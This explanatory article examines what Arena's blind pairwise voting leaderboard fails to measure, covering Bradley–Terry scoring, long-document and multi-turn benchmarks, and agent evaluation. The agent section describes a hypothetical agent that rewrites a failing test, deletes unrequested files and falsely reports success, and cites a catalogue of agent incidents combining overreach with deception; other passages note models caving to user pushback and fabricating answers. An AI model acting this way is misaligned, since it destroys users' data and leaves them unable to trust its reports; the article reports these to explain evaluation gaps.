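# What blind head-to-head voting on chatbot answers fails to measure

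## How votes become a ranking, and what a vote can register

Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a question or a task, two unnamed models answer it side by side, and the visitor picks the better answer. Arena calls each comparison a battle. A statistical procedure turns the results of all battles into one score per model, and Arena publishes the scores as a leaderboard. The site runs separate leaderboards for images, video, web search and other uses. The original, Text Arena, ranks models on written answers.

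A model's Text Arena score estimates how often people who see two answers to the same prompt would pick that model's answer over another's. This is narrower than general quality. Models also differ in how well they use a very long document, how consistent they stay over many turns, whether they admit that they do not know, which requests they decline, and how they behave when they control a computer. The mechanics of the vote largely determine which of these differences affect the score.

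Researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the site as Chatbot Arena in April 2023. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described the method and the first 240,000 votes, which came from about 90,000 users and covered more than 50 models. The site had collected 1.5 million votes by the time Chiang and colleagues presented the work at a machine-learning conference in 2024. Renamed LMArena, the project became a company in spring 2025, and it took its present name, Arena, on 28 January 2026 (Arena, 2026). The company earns its money from the industry it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026) reported annualized revenue of $100 million from a paid service that analyses models for AI laboratories and other firms.

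In the June 2026 post *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, counted more than 700 million conversations, 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors across the whole platform. That is roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations, since many visitors chat but never vote. Text Arena accounts for a small part of the votes. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 9,241,799 votes on 427 models there, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at 1,527 points.

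### One battle, step by step

Battle mode starts with an empty text box instead of preset questions, because Arena's founders wanted prompts as varied as those in real use. They also had voters choose between two answers instead of scoring them. Chiang and colleagues reasoned that nobody could hold so many different voters to one scoring scheme, and that choosing between two answers doesn't require one.

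Once the visitor sends a prompt, the site draws two models and shows their answers without names. Under Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (updated April 2026), at least one model in each battle must be publicly available. New and leading models may be drawn more often, and companies may enter unreleased models under codenames.

The visitor reads both answers and then votes that the first is better, the second is better, they are tied, or both are bad. A visitor who cannot decide can send the same pair of models more prompts and vote later. The site shows the models' names as soon as the visitor votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count toward the rankings. The visitor can continue the conversation after voting, but the site brings in a new anonymous pair for the next vote.

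Anyone can vote. Arena describes its voters as AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. Chiang and colleagues expected a narrower group, mainly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models, and warned that this could bias the sample.

Many visitors skip battle mode and chat directly with a model they have chosen. In March 2026 the site began converting a tenth of these direct sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the resulting votes have counted toward the ranking since 12 May. These battles start partway through a conversation, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder.

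The rules allow a visitor to paste in a long report or talk for an hour before voting, but most people do neither. In the data up to January 2024, the average conversation lasted 1.3 turns (a turn is one prompt with its answer). The average prompt was 94.9 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, or about seventy words of English. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* covers 17 April to 25 July 2025. Among first votes in a session, gathered after a redesign of the site that May, 17.76% came after more than one turn and 13.46% fell into a category for long queries. About 70% of all votes were the first in their session.

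"Short and single-turn" therefore describes users' habits, which can change. The 2025 figures predate the battles drawn from direct chats, and those battles probably raised both shares.

### From votes to scores

Before calculating anything, Arena throws some votes out. One filter removes conversations in which the visitor tried to make a model reveal its identity, for instance by asking its name. In July 2025 these made up less than 4% of votes. Another filter thins out identical prompts sent by thousands of people, which removed about 10% of votes at that time. A third, added in September 2025, drops users whose voting pattern looks arbitrary.

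The remaining votes go into the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors who meet in pairs. It assigns each AI model one number, its rating R, and ties the chance of winning to the difference between two ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time. A 100-point lead gives a 64% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead gives a 91% chance, or odds of ten to one. The number 400 only sets the size of a point. The chess rating system Elo, which Arena used at first, has the same scale. Elo adjusts the ratings after every game, while the Bradley–Terry calculation takes all battles together and finds the ratings that make the recorded results most probable. Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley–Terry because it gives better statistical estimates.

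Differences at the top are small on this scale. On 22 November 2026 the model in fifteenth place had 1,493 points, 34 fewer than the leader. The leader would win about 55 of every 100 battles between them, according to the formula.

Only the differences between ratings matter, because adding 50 points to every rating would change no prediction. The scale therefore needs a fixed point, and in its 2025 analysis LMArena set one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114. Because ratings are relative, flaws that all models share can go unmeasured. If every model on the list began to invent sources at the same rate, and voters disliked it equally in all of them, no score would move. Voters can press "both are bad", but that verdict does not favour either model.

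Arena makes several corrections when it fits the formula. It gives less weight to battles between frequently drawn pairs, so that the sampling policy does not bias the ratings. In battles that began as direct chats, Arena found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and that models did better when the earlier turns came from a model from the same company. It now estimates and removes both effects. It also applies style control, which corrects for the influence of length and formatting on voters. A model enters the table with at least 1,000 votes, and usually more.

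Each score comes with a margin that gives its confidence interval. Arena's Text Arena table from mid-November 2026 gave Gemini 4 Carbon 1526±10 on 4,273 votes and Gemini 4 Argon 1522±5 on 20,779. If Arena repeatedly collected new votes from the same kinds of people on the same kinds of prompts, and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rating. (The worked example in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source code behind the tables, uses 95%.) Precision grows more slowly than the number of votes. Argon had nearly five times as many votes as Carbon, but its interval was half as wide.

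Arena also publishes the same table without ties. The vote counts there are about a quarter lower, which suggests that roughly one vote in four names no winner. Ties pull models' scores together, so leaving them out raises the leading model's score from 1,526 to 1,550 and widens its margin from 10 to 13.

Besides the plain rank, Arena gives each model a rank spread, which runs from its best possible rank to its worst. The best is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches higher than the bottom of the model's own. In the mid-November table, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro stood 24th with 1485±10, but its true place could have been anywhere from 9th to 50th.

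### What the format does well

The first argument for this method is that it avoids some weaknesses of the usual alternative, a fixed exam with an answer key. Exam questions leak onto the internet and can end up in a model's training data, so a good result may reflect memory. Arena's visitors write new prompts every day. Their prompts also cover a range of topics that few examiners would think of. Chiang and colleagues sorted them by topic and found 600 clusters, from poetry to database queries, the largest of which held 1% of the total. The early conversations were in more than 100 languages.

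Exams also work poorly for tasks with no single right answer, such as writing a wedding speech or explaining inflation to a ten-year-old. The person who wanted the speech can still tell which of two drafts is more useful, and on Arena the judge is usually the person who asked. Arena hides the models' names to keep a company's reputation from influencing that judgement. It has also published its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check the calculations.

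These are real advantages, and it is hard to think of a more direct way to measure which chatbot people like better in everyday use. The founders had roughly that question in mind. On their conference poster, Chiang and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". In the paper, they acknowledged that they had studied helpfulness but not safety, and that prompts typed into a chat website might not represent use in businesses or specialist fields.

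### Five conditions for a trait to count

Suppose one model has a trait, good or bad, that its rivals lack. The trait can affect the ranking only if five conditions hold.

1. Prompts must call for it. A model that loses the thread in a 300-page contract pays no price if nobody pastes in a contract.
2. The answer must show it. A model that would contradict itself on the twentieth turn looks faultless to a visitor who votes after the first.
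3. The voter must detect it. An invented court case reads exactly like a real one until somebody looks it up.
4. The voter must value it. A visitor may see perfectly well that one model admitted ignorance, and still prefer the model that gave a confident answer.
5. It must arise often enough to move the score. A dangerous error in the dose of a medicine, made once in 10,000 answers, disappears among the other 9,999.

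Chiang and colleagues provide some early evidence on the first of these conditions. They compared two models of the time, GPT-4 and the weaker Llama-2-70B, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with another AI model as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of comparisons on programming games in Python and 53.3% on film recommendations. The gap in ability was the same throughout but showed only on tasks that required that ability, so a site full of film questions would have ranked the two models almost level.

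In a test of detection reported in the same paper, researchers asked Berkeley graduate students to rejudge a random sample of 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, and another between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. These expert judges did not know which model had written each answer. They checked factual claims with a search engine and other outside sources, which took three to five minutes per battle. The original voters agreed with an expert in 73% to 83% of cases, and the experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%.

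Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality, which seems fair for an overall preference. They attributed most of the remaining gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Against Llama-2-13B, ordinary voters gave GPT-4-Turbo the win in 81.2% of battles, while the two fact-checking experts did so in 89.4% and 86.9%. Voters who do not check facts see less difference between a strong model and a weak one. The samples were small and the models are long obsolete. Current models make fewer crude mistakes, so those that remain may well be harder to catch without looking something up.

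The effect on the ranking depends on which of the five conditions fails. If prompts never call for a trait, or voters miss it, the trait has no effect on the ranking. If voters notice a flaw and like it, chatbots with that flaw rank higher.

### How far a flaw moves the score

The Bradley–Terry formula makes it possible to put rough numbers on this. Take two models that are equal in everything voters notice, so that each wins half of the battles between them. Then change one of them in a single respect. The percentages below are illustrative, and a tie counts as half a win. Turned around, the formula gives the difference in rating that belongs to any win rate P:

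R_A − R_B = 400 × log10(P / (1 − P))

In the first case, the altered model fails on 1% of prompts, plainly enough to lose every vote on them. It still wins half the votes on the other 99%. Its overall win rate is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.495, or 49.5%, which the formula converts to a drop of about 3.5 points.

Now suppose the model fails just as often, but the failure is harder to see and voters notice it only one time in five. When they miss it, they choose as if the two answers were equally good. The model then loses outright on 0.2% of prompts and wins 49.9% of battles overall, and the drop shrinks to about 0.7 points.

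In the last case, the altered model gives a made-up answer on 5% of prompts, where its twin answers "I don't know." Voters like to get an answer, so they choose the fabrication 60% of the time. The altered model's win rate is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.505, a gain of about 3.5 points.

All three results follow from one approximation, which holds for closely matched models:

change in score ≈ 695 × (share of prompts affected) × (share of cases noticed) × (win rate when noticed − 0.5)

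One percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 points of score. Because the factors are multiplied, a small value for any one shrinks the whole product, which is why rare or hidden traits have so little effect on the score. Ordinary appeal can also easily offset a serious defect. A model that loses every battle on 4% of prompts breaks even if it wins 52.1% of the rest, and slightly warmer or clearer writing might be enough for that.

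The 3.5-point figure is an approximation, because the drop depends on the opponent. A model that always fails on 1% of prompts drops by about 5.8 rating points against a weaker opponent it would otherwise beat 70% of the time. If the opponent fails on the same prompts, the rating doesn't drop. Arena's ratings combine results against many opponents, so real shifts would vary around these figures.

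Among the twenty leading models in Arena's mid-November list, the margins ran from ±3 to ±10, with a median of ±5. A change of 3.5 points is smaller than most of these margins. Even two models at ±3 must score more than 6 points apart before their intervals separate. A change of 0.7 points is far too small to detect with these margins. Judging by how they shrink as votes accumulate, a margin of ±0.7 would take a million votes or more for a single model, and the twenty leaders had between about 4,300 and 89,000 votes each.

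A score change too small to be statistically significant can still change a model's rank, because scores in the middle of the table are close together. The model in 33rd place had 1,476 points, and losing 3.5 would have moved it down more than ten places, below models whose intervals overlapped with its own both before and after the loss. Its plain rank would have fallen markedly, but its rank spread would hardly have changed.

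More votes would help in the first two cases, at least in principle, because a large enough sample can reveal even a tiny penalty. They would not correct the third, where the error lies in what voters prefer. A larger sample would only make the fabricating model's 3.5-point lead more certain.

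## Long documents and long conversations

Text Arena shows little about how well a model reads a long document or keeps track of a long conversation, mainly because few visitors bring either one to a battle. The average prompt in the early data had 95 tokens, while a 200-page report has about 100,000. Visitors who do submit a long report can't tell what a summary has left out if they haven't read the report themselves. It is easier for them to notice when a model forgets something they said earlier in a conversation. Someone who mentioned a nut allergy three messages ago will probably notice almonds in a recipe.

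### Taking in a long text and using it

AI companies advertise the size of a model's context window, which is the most text it can take in at once. Arena began listing this figure beside its scores in spring 2026, as its *March 2026* (2026) announced. The figure is only a limit on the input, and two models with the same window can differ greatly in what they do with the text inside it.

In a common early check, known as needle in a haystack, testers hide one odd fact in the middle of a long text and ask the model about it. In the original version, the question and the hidden sentence share words, so the model can answer by matching them. Chroma, a company that makes database software for AI applications, describes a harder variant from a test called NoLiMa. The question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the only relevant fact in the text is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum.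 To answer, the model must know that Kiasma is in Helsinki and infer that Yuki has been there. Models do worse on this as the surrounding text gets longer.

Answering a question in office work usually requires several passages at once, so a model that reliably finds single sentences can still get the answer wrong. For example, a lawyer who asks which of a company's contracts would lapse if the company were sold needs the relevant clause from each contract, the definitions it relies on, and a note of any contract that has no such clause.

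### How a long-document test works

AA-LCR is a targeted benchmark, a test built to measure one named trait. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, created it after concluding that simple retrieval tests greatly overstate how well models handle long inputs. It has 100 questions on 30 sets of documents, which average about 100,000 tokens (roughly 75,000 words) each. Of the questions, 63 draw on company reports and the rest on material such as government consultations, legal documents and academic papers.

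In one typical task, the model receives several company reports and has to compare a financial measure across them. The answer doesn't appear in any of them, so the model has to find the right figures in different reports, ignore similar ones for other years or divisions, and do the calculation.

Students wrote the questions and tried them on weaker models to make sure they were hard enough. Human testers then attempted them with the same documents, and each typically got only 40% to 60% right on the first try. The testers largely agreed with the official answers when they saw them afterwards. Artificial Analysis kept only questions that at least one tester had answered correctly. To score a model, Artificial Analysis has another language model compare each answer with the official one and mark it correct or incorrect.

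In August 2025 the best model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR*, OpenAI's o3, scored 69% and the worst scored 14%. By November 2026 Kimi K3 led the revised test, *AA-LCR v1.1*, with 88.7%, ahead of Step 5 Preview (88.3%) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (86.3%). Because the test was revised, these scores can't be compared exactly with those from 2025, but the best models have clearly improved. A single model proves little, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, third on this test, ranked 24th in Text Arena the same month, and even the best rank in its spread there was well below third.

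The leading scores on AA-LCR are near 90%, which leaves limited room to separate the best models. Artificial Analysis now also runs GDP.pdf, which sets tasks on long professional documents and grades the results against detailed criteria, and MLCR-AA, which uses the fragmented medical records that insurance staff have to piece together. *LongBench Pro* (2026) is larger, with 1,500 samples in two languages and results for 46 models. It found that reasoning at length before answering mostly helps models trained to do so. Models without that training gained little when prompted to reason, and some did worse.

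Some developers also publish their own long-document results, but not all do. Stanford CRFM therefore started *HELM Long Context* (2025), which tests recent models from different companies on the same tasks.

### What a voter can tell about a 200-page file

Suppose a visitor uploads a 200-page loan agreement and asks for every event that would let the bank demand early repayment. The agreement contains nine. One model lists all nine, while the other accurately lists six, with page references and a tidy summary. The list of six looks complete on its own. The visitor would have to read the agreement to know that three events are missing, and they asked a model so that they wouldn't have to read it. The AA-LCR testers had the documents and were trying to answer correctly, but they still missed about half the questions.

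Showing the answers side by side helps the visitor notice omissions. If one answer includes an event that the other lacks, the visitor can check the document, much as the AA-LCR testers recognised correct answers once they saw them. This takes patience, because the visitor has to compare the lists item by item and then open the file to see whether the model made up the extra event. If both models miss the same event, comparing their answers won't reveal the omission.

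On 3 March 2026 Arena added Document Arena, a separate leaderboard for questions about PDF files that visitors upload. Visitors can ask the models to summarize a file, extract particular information, or answer direct questions about it. Their votes between two answers determine the ranking, as in Text Arena.

This solves much of the shortage of votes on document tasks, since every battle now involves a document. It does less to ensure that voters notice errors. Some visitors upload a contract they negotiated themselves and are very well placed to judge the answers. Others upload a report because they have not read it. The two groups' votes are hard to separate in a leaderboard. Some PDFs are also short, so some battles will be about two-page letters that almost any model can handle.

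The Bradley–Terry formula gives an idea of the sizes involved. In an example with invented numbers, one of two otherwise equally liked models gives incomplete answers on half of all long documents. Voters notice a quarter of these omissions and then always choose the other model.

| Setting | Drop in the weaker reader's score |
|---|---|
| 2% of prompts include a long document | about 0.9 points |
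| Every prompt includes a long document | about 44 points |
| The same, and voters notice every omission | about 191 points |

The first row resembles Text Arena, where the flaw's effect would be smaller than the margin of error. The second resembles a Document Arena with only long files. There the ranking would put the two models in the right order but show less than a quarter of the difference that fully informed voters would produce. If the weaker reader also wrote more appealing summaries, that model could still rank higher.

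Text Arena has its own partial remedy, a category for longer queries. Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights* lists it among the categories added over time to show which model suits which use. A ranking based only on those queries gives more weight to careful reading, but voters still have the same difficulty judging the answers.

Long inputs are far more common in Agent Mode, another part of Arena's site, where visitors give a model a whole job to do with tools such as a terminal and web search. When Arena launched its agent leaderboard in June 2026, it reported that about 32% of recent sessions had at least 128,000 input tokens in the final turn. About 22% had at least 256,000, and 8% had a million or more.

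Even the lowest of these thresholds is about 1,350 times the length of the average early Text Arena prompt. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because an agent's input includes files, tool results and all earlier messages, while the prompt figure covers only what a person typed. People also choose Agent Mode for big jobs. But roughly a third of these sessions are long enough for the kind of reading AA-LCR tests to matter, and Arena ranks the models in them by users' reactions and tool errors instead of blind votes.

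### Keeping track of a conversation

A conversation can go wrong long before it reaches 100,000 tokens. *MultiChallenge*, a test from Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, covers four ways this happens. A model may stop following an instruction the user gave at the start. It may fail to connect details the user mentioned in passing. It may lose track of the versions when the user revises a text over several rounds. Or it may contradict its own earlier answers, for instance by agreeing with whatever the user has just claimed.

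In one test conversation, the user gives a reason to avoid nuts and later asks for dessert recipes. An AI judge, a language model that assesses the output of other models, grades the final answer. It receives only that answer and one yes-or-no question about whether any recipe contains nuts.

Scale Labs first gave AI judges the entire conversation and asked for a verdict, but their verdicts matched those of experienced human raters only 36% of the time. When the judges were asked the narrow question instead, agreement rose to 93%. Arena's voters get no such question, but they wrote the earlier messages and usually remember what they wanted. They are probably better judges of this kind of failure than a language model that has only the transcript, but most of them vote before the failure can occur.

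MultiChallenge is deliberately hard. It includes only conversations that at least three of six leading models from 2024 failed, so a score of 60% does not mean that a model fails in 40% of ordinary chats. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, March 2026) reported a best overall score of 65.67%, for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 81.96% on recalling what the user had said. Models scored lowest on average when revising earlier versions of their own work, with a mean of about 38.5% and a best score of 57.5%.

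In October 2026 Scale Labs listed GPT 6.1 Sol at 81.95% and Gemini 4 Argon at 78.70%, with margins of error of four to five points. Both scores exceed 66%, which Gupta and Siegel had thought might be a soft ceiling for then-current methods.

Short battles almost never test, for example, whether a chatbot can combine earlier drafts. A user who asks for the second draft with the opening of the third must already have seen three drafts. Most visitors vote long before that point, so very few votes can have reflected such a request.

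Holding a sound position under pressure also takes more than one turn, because the user has to push back. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios, many with escalating messages. In one scenario, the user presents a business whose finances do not add up and, after the model criticises them, claims to have experience with a start-up accelerator. The model passes if it keeps to its criticism and fails if it reverses itself because of the claimed authority. The user sends some of the escalating messages only if the model has begun to waver.

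Pass rates ranged from 42.8% for Mistral Large 3 to 90.0% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These figures cover the whole benchmark, which also tests safety, manipulation and acceptance of human oversight, so they don't measure firmness alone. An AI judge did the grading, and its scores had a 0.84 correlation with those of human raters on a sample of 50 scenarios.

On Arena, the user who pushes back also casts the vote, and may well prefer a model that gives in. Arena noticed a related pattern in its agent sessions, where models that object to a request tend to sound firm but then yield when the user insists.

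### The same task in one message or in several

The best-known evidence on long conversations comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025). They split tasks from existing tests into pieces and compared how well a model did when it got the whole task at once and when it got the pieces one by one.

One of the tasks is a school arithmetic problem. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Eight melt per hour, which leaves a net gain of 12, so he needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will take before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The target, the production rate and the melting follow in separate messages. A model that answers after receiving only the target and the rate will get three hours. After the message about melting, it should recalculate from the start, but it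 may adjust its earlier answer instead.

A second language model simulated the user. It was given the full task, revealed at most one piece of it per turn, and selected the piece that best fitted the tested model's last reply. Laban and colleagues used about 600 tasks of six kinds: Python functions, database queries, commands to other software, arithmetic, captions for tables, and summaries of about twenty documents. They tested 15 models and ran each task ten times in each condition, which produced more than 200,000 conversations.

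Every model did worse when the task was split into pieces over several turns, by 39% on average. The wording of the pieces explains little of this drop, because the models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in a single message. In a smaller experiment with two OpenAI models, splitting the task over just two turns was enough to lower performance.

Laban and colleagues also split the decline into lower aptitude and higher unreliability. They defined aptitude as a model's performance in its better runs, measured by the 90th percentile of its ten scores on a task, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, leaving good and bad runs on the same task about 50 points apart. Setting the models to their least random mode did not eliminate the gap.

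Votes would measure such unreliability poorly, even if every visitor held long conversations. Each battle shows one run per model, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only wins and losses. A model that gives a decent answer every time and one that alternates between excellent and useless answers can win equally often and so get the same Arena score. A business choosing between them would care a great deal about the difference.

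The researchers traced the failures to models proposing full solutions too early, filling gaps with assumptions, relying too much on their previous attempts, and neglecting information from the middle of the conversation. Long-winded answers made the failures worse, probably because they contained more assumptions. Repeating the user's requirements recovered only part of the loss. On four of the six kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the full instruction, 59.1 with the pieces, and 76.6 when a final message restated all the pieces.

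The set-up is arguably artificial, since few people give out their requirements one fact at a time, but the simulated users were easier to deal with than real ones. They never changed their minds, and by the end they had always supplied everything the model needed. The scoring was also lenient, because each conversation received the score of its best attempt. Laban and colleagues pointed out in the 2026 conference version of the paper that this could give a model several tries when the task came in pieces, but only one when it came whole.

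### Newer models

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average drop shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Results improved most on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

In September 2026, Li, Li and colleagues reran the tasks on five models, two of them released that year, in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They measured the loss in points on a 100-point scale, so their figures are not directly comparable with the percentages above. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4. The three older models lost between 19.3 (GPT-4o) and 22.4 (Qwen3-14B).

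Luna and Grok have successors now, and the loss may have shrunk further since. For a leaderboard, the order of the models matters more than the average. Grok 4.5 had the best score of the five when it received the whole task at once, but Luna's score fell less when the pieces came one by one. A ranking based on single messages would therefore be an unreliable guide to how well these models handle a long exchange.

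*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) found a similar pattern in answers to real patients' medical questions and follow-ups, which an AI judge scored out of 100. From the first question to the third, GPT-5 fell from 75.2 to 59.0, GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2, and Claude Haiku lost 25 points from a starting score of 72.3. Comparing only first answers would miss that the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4o narrowed from 17.0 points to 8.8.

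Researchers disagree about the cause. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models have the necessary ability but misjudge what the user wants while the request is still incomplete. Its method for correcting these misjudgments reduced the losses considerably. The training experiment in *Found in Conversation* (2026) fits that view. After a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, was trained to hold back while information was missing and then answer as it would have answered a complete request, its score on split-up tasks rose from 44.7% to 71.7%.

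The loss also varies a good deal between systems. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) examined systems that look up documents before answering. Some lost accuracy as soon as the researchers reworded a question into conversational clues, and others found the right evidence but failed to use it over several turns. At least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance. If training can remove most of the problem and some models hardly have it, then models differ in a way that matters to users and that a vote after one answer cannot measure.

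### One message for two models

Text Arena has a multi-turn category, which ranks models on battles where the visitor sent more than one prompt before voting. The prompts do not have to be related, so asking for a poem and then for a pasta recipe counts as a multi-turn conversation. Laban and colleagues criticised many earlier multi-turn tests for the same reason. If each turn can stand alone, the test will overestimate how well a model combines information from several turns.

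Conversations with several turns bring a different complication, because the site sends each follow-up to both models even though their conversations diverge after the first reply. Identical prompts seem necessary for a fair comparison, but a follow-up that suits one conversation may not suit the other. For example, suppose a visitor asks for a plan to prepare for a ten-kilometre race. Model A asks how much the visitor runs now, while Model B assumes a beginner and writes a twelve-week schedule. If the visitor then writes "I already run 20 km a week", the message answers A's question, but B has to infer that its schedule is too easy. If the visitor instead writes "move the Tuesday run to Wednesday", the message makes no sense in A's conversation because A hasn't written a schedule.

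In a battle, both models receive the same follow-up message, whereas a person talking to each model separately would have written two different ones. The second answers therefore depend partly on which of the first answers the visitor chose to address. Many battles should even this out to some extent, but a model whose first replies are unusual, for example because it often asks questions, may regularly receive follow-ups meant for its opponent.

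A model that asks a clarifying question before answering may already be at a disadvantage on the first turn. A visitor who votes after one reply sees that question next to another model's full answer, and it would be natural to choose the answer. How often voters do this is unclear, but if most of them do, Text Arena rewards answering too early, which Laban and colleagues found was one of the habits that made models go wrong in longer conversations.

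Li and colleagues tested how much a model's earlier replies affect its later ones. They took finished conversations, replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its last answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong result, this turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. The average score rose only slightly, from 55.0 to 57.7.

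Li and colleagues also replaced single replies in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. In 63.7% of these, changing just one reply improved the final result. An early reply that looks harmless can therefore lead to a wrong answer several turns later. A visitor who votes right away will miss this, and one who votes at the end casts a single vote on the whole exchange, which doesn't show where it went wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real users might have written something else if the model had replied differently. In a live battle, the visitor can't write a separate follow-up to each model.

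The battles drawn from direct chats supply more of the long conversation history that Text Arena otherwise lacks. Both models have to read the earlier turns, follow earlier instructions and perhaps correct a mistake. In most cases, however, another model wrote the earlier replies. The battle then tests how well the two models continue a conversation that another model began, and cannot show whether either would have contradicted itself or stuck to its own wrong answer.

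Arena also corrects for the advantage a model has when the earlier replies came from the same company's models. Some of that advantage may come from a model continuing its own reasoning more coherently. If so, the correction removes part of the consistency that a long conversation could have revealed.

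## Agents that use tools over many steps

A vote on an agent's result covers very little of the agent's work. An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools, and it does most of this out of sight, whereas someone chatting with a model can at least read everything it writes. A person who asks an agent to repair a website gets a short closing message and perhaps a working page, but the agent may have run dozens of commands, changed files and hit errors that the message leaves out.

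### What a vote on the result leaves out

In a hypothetical example, an online shop charges the wrong sales tax, and its owner asks two agents to fix it. Both report that the tax is now correct and that all tests pass. The first agent found a mistake in the formula, corrected one line and ran the tests. The second never found the mistake. It added a special rule for the one product the owner had mentioned, rewrote a test that still failed, and deleted a folder of old invoices because the disk was full. The owner looks up that product, sees the right tax in both versions, and has no reason to prefer either.

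The owner would care about the difference if they knew of it. The second agent destroyed records nobody had asked it to touch and gave a false report. It may also have cost several times as much, since AI companies charge for the text a model reads and writes at every step.

Errors that an agent repairs are a less clear case. If an agent breaks the site and then fixes it, the owner ends up with the same site as if the agent had never broken it. But a business that wants to run an agent unattended would want to know how often this happens, because the agent may not be able to repair the next error.

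Agents that exceed their task often hide it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection), and 25 of the 44 involve both. These are collected incidents, so they don't show how common this behavior is, but they suggest that users often can't rely on an agent's own report to learn that it overstepped.

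Of the five conditions for a trait to affect a ranking, the second and third are the main problems here. Real jobs constantly require honest reporting and respect for permissions, but the result doesn't show these traits and the user doesn't notice when they are missing. In one week before the June 2026 launch of its agent leaderboard, Arena counted 40.3 million lines of code written in Agent Mode, or roughly 1,000 lines per coding session. Few people will read that much code before deciding whether they are satisfied.

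### Agent Arena, step by step

Arena launched Agent Arena on 4 June 2026 without its usual head-to-head battles. A user works with a single agent in a long thread, sometimes over hundreds of turns, and never sees another agent's answer.

In Arena's Agent Mode, the user describes a job and uploads any files the agent needs. Arena then picks a model at random to be the orchestrator, the main model that decides which tools to call. The agent works in a sandbox, a separate computer environment for the session, where it can run commands, write files and search the web. The user can approve or disapprove of the work, correct it, download it or ask for more. Arena records all this and calculates the scores from it. The site doesn't reveal the orchestrator's name, even after the user has given feedback (Arena, 2026).

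The random draw makes the comparison fair because every model gets the same mix of easy and hard jobs, apart from chance. If users picked their own models, people with the hardest jobs might choose the strongest one, and its success rate would look worse than it should.

The tasks varied widely. Of the 160,480 that Arena counted in the week before the launch, 17.5% were writing code, 10.8% research, 10.6% planning and brainstorming, and 8.9% debugging. Sessions averaged about 16.5 tool calls, but nearly a quarter used no tools. Those sessions were ordinary chats in an agent's interface, so they provide little evidence of how agents use tools.

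When a response from the randomly drawn model is likely to fail and leave the session broken, Arena may switch to another model so that the user can continue. If the user then approves the finished work, the replacement deserves part of the credit. Excluding these sessions would also inflate the first model's score, because it would remove some of that model's worst failures. A fair score would count the breakdown against the model that caused it.

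### The first five signals

Arena calls each behaviour it scores a signal. Arena began with five:

- **Confirmed success.** The user marks the task as a success or a failure with a button. The last verdict on the task counts.
- **Praise vs. complaint.** The task is a success if the user's messages contain more explicit praise ("looks great") than explicit complaint ("this is broken").
- **Steerability.** After the user corrects the agent, the correction succeeds if the user accepts the fix, and fails if the user rejects it or gives up.
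- **Bash recovery.** Bash is the language in which agents type commands into a terminal. When a command fails through the agent's own fault, Arena counts the further commands until one runs without an error, and adds a penalty if the agent gives up.
- **Tool hallucination.** The task is a failure if the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist.

The last two come from the agent's interactions with the computer, and they count whether or not a voter notices anything. An ordinary battle provides neither.

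### Estimating a model's effect

For each signal, Arena estimates how much better or worse sessions turn out with a given model than with an average one. It calls the method causal tracing. In plain notation, for a list of M models:

effect of model m = (mean outcome in m's sessions) − (baseline)

baseline = sum of (w × Y) / sum of w, taken over all sessions

Here Y is the outcome of a session, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure. The weight w is 1/M divided by the probability that Arena drew that session's model. As in Text Arena, the weights correct for uneven sampling, since otherwise the "average model" would mostly reflect the models drawn most often.

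A small example with invented numbers has three models and 1,000 sessions.

| Model | Chance of being drawn | Sessions | Successes | Success rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 500 | 350 | 70% | +10 points |
| B | 30% | 300 | 180 | 60% | 0 |
| C | 20% | 200 | 100 | 50% | −10 points |

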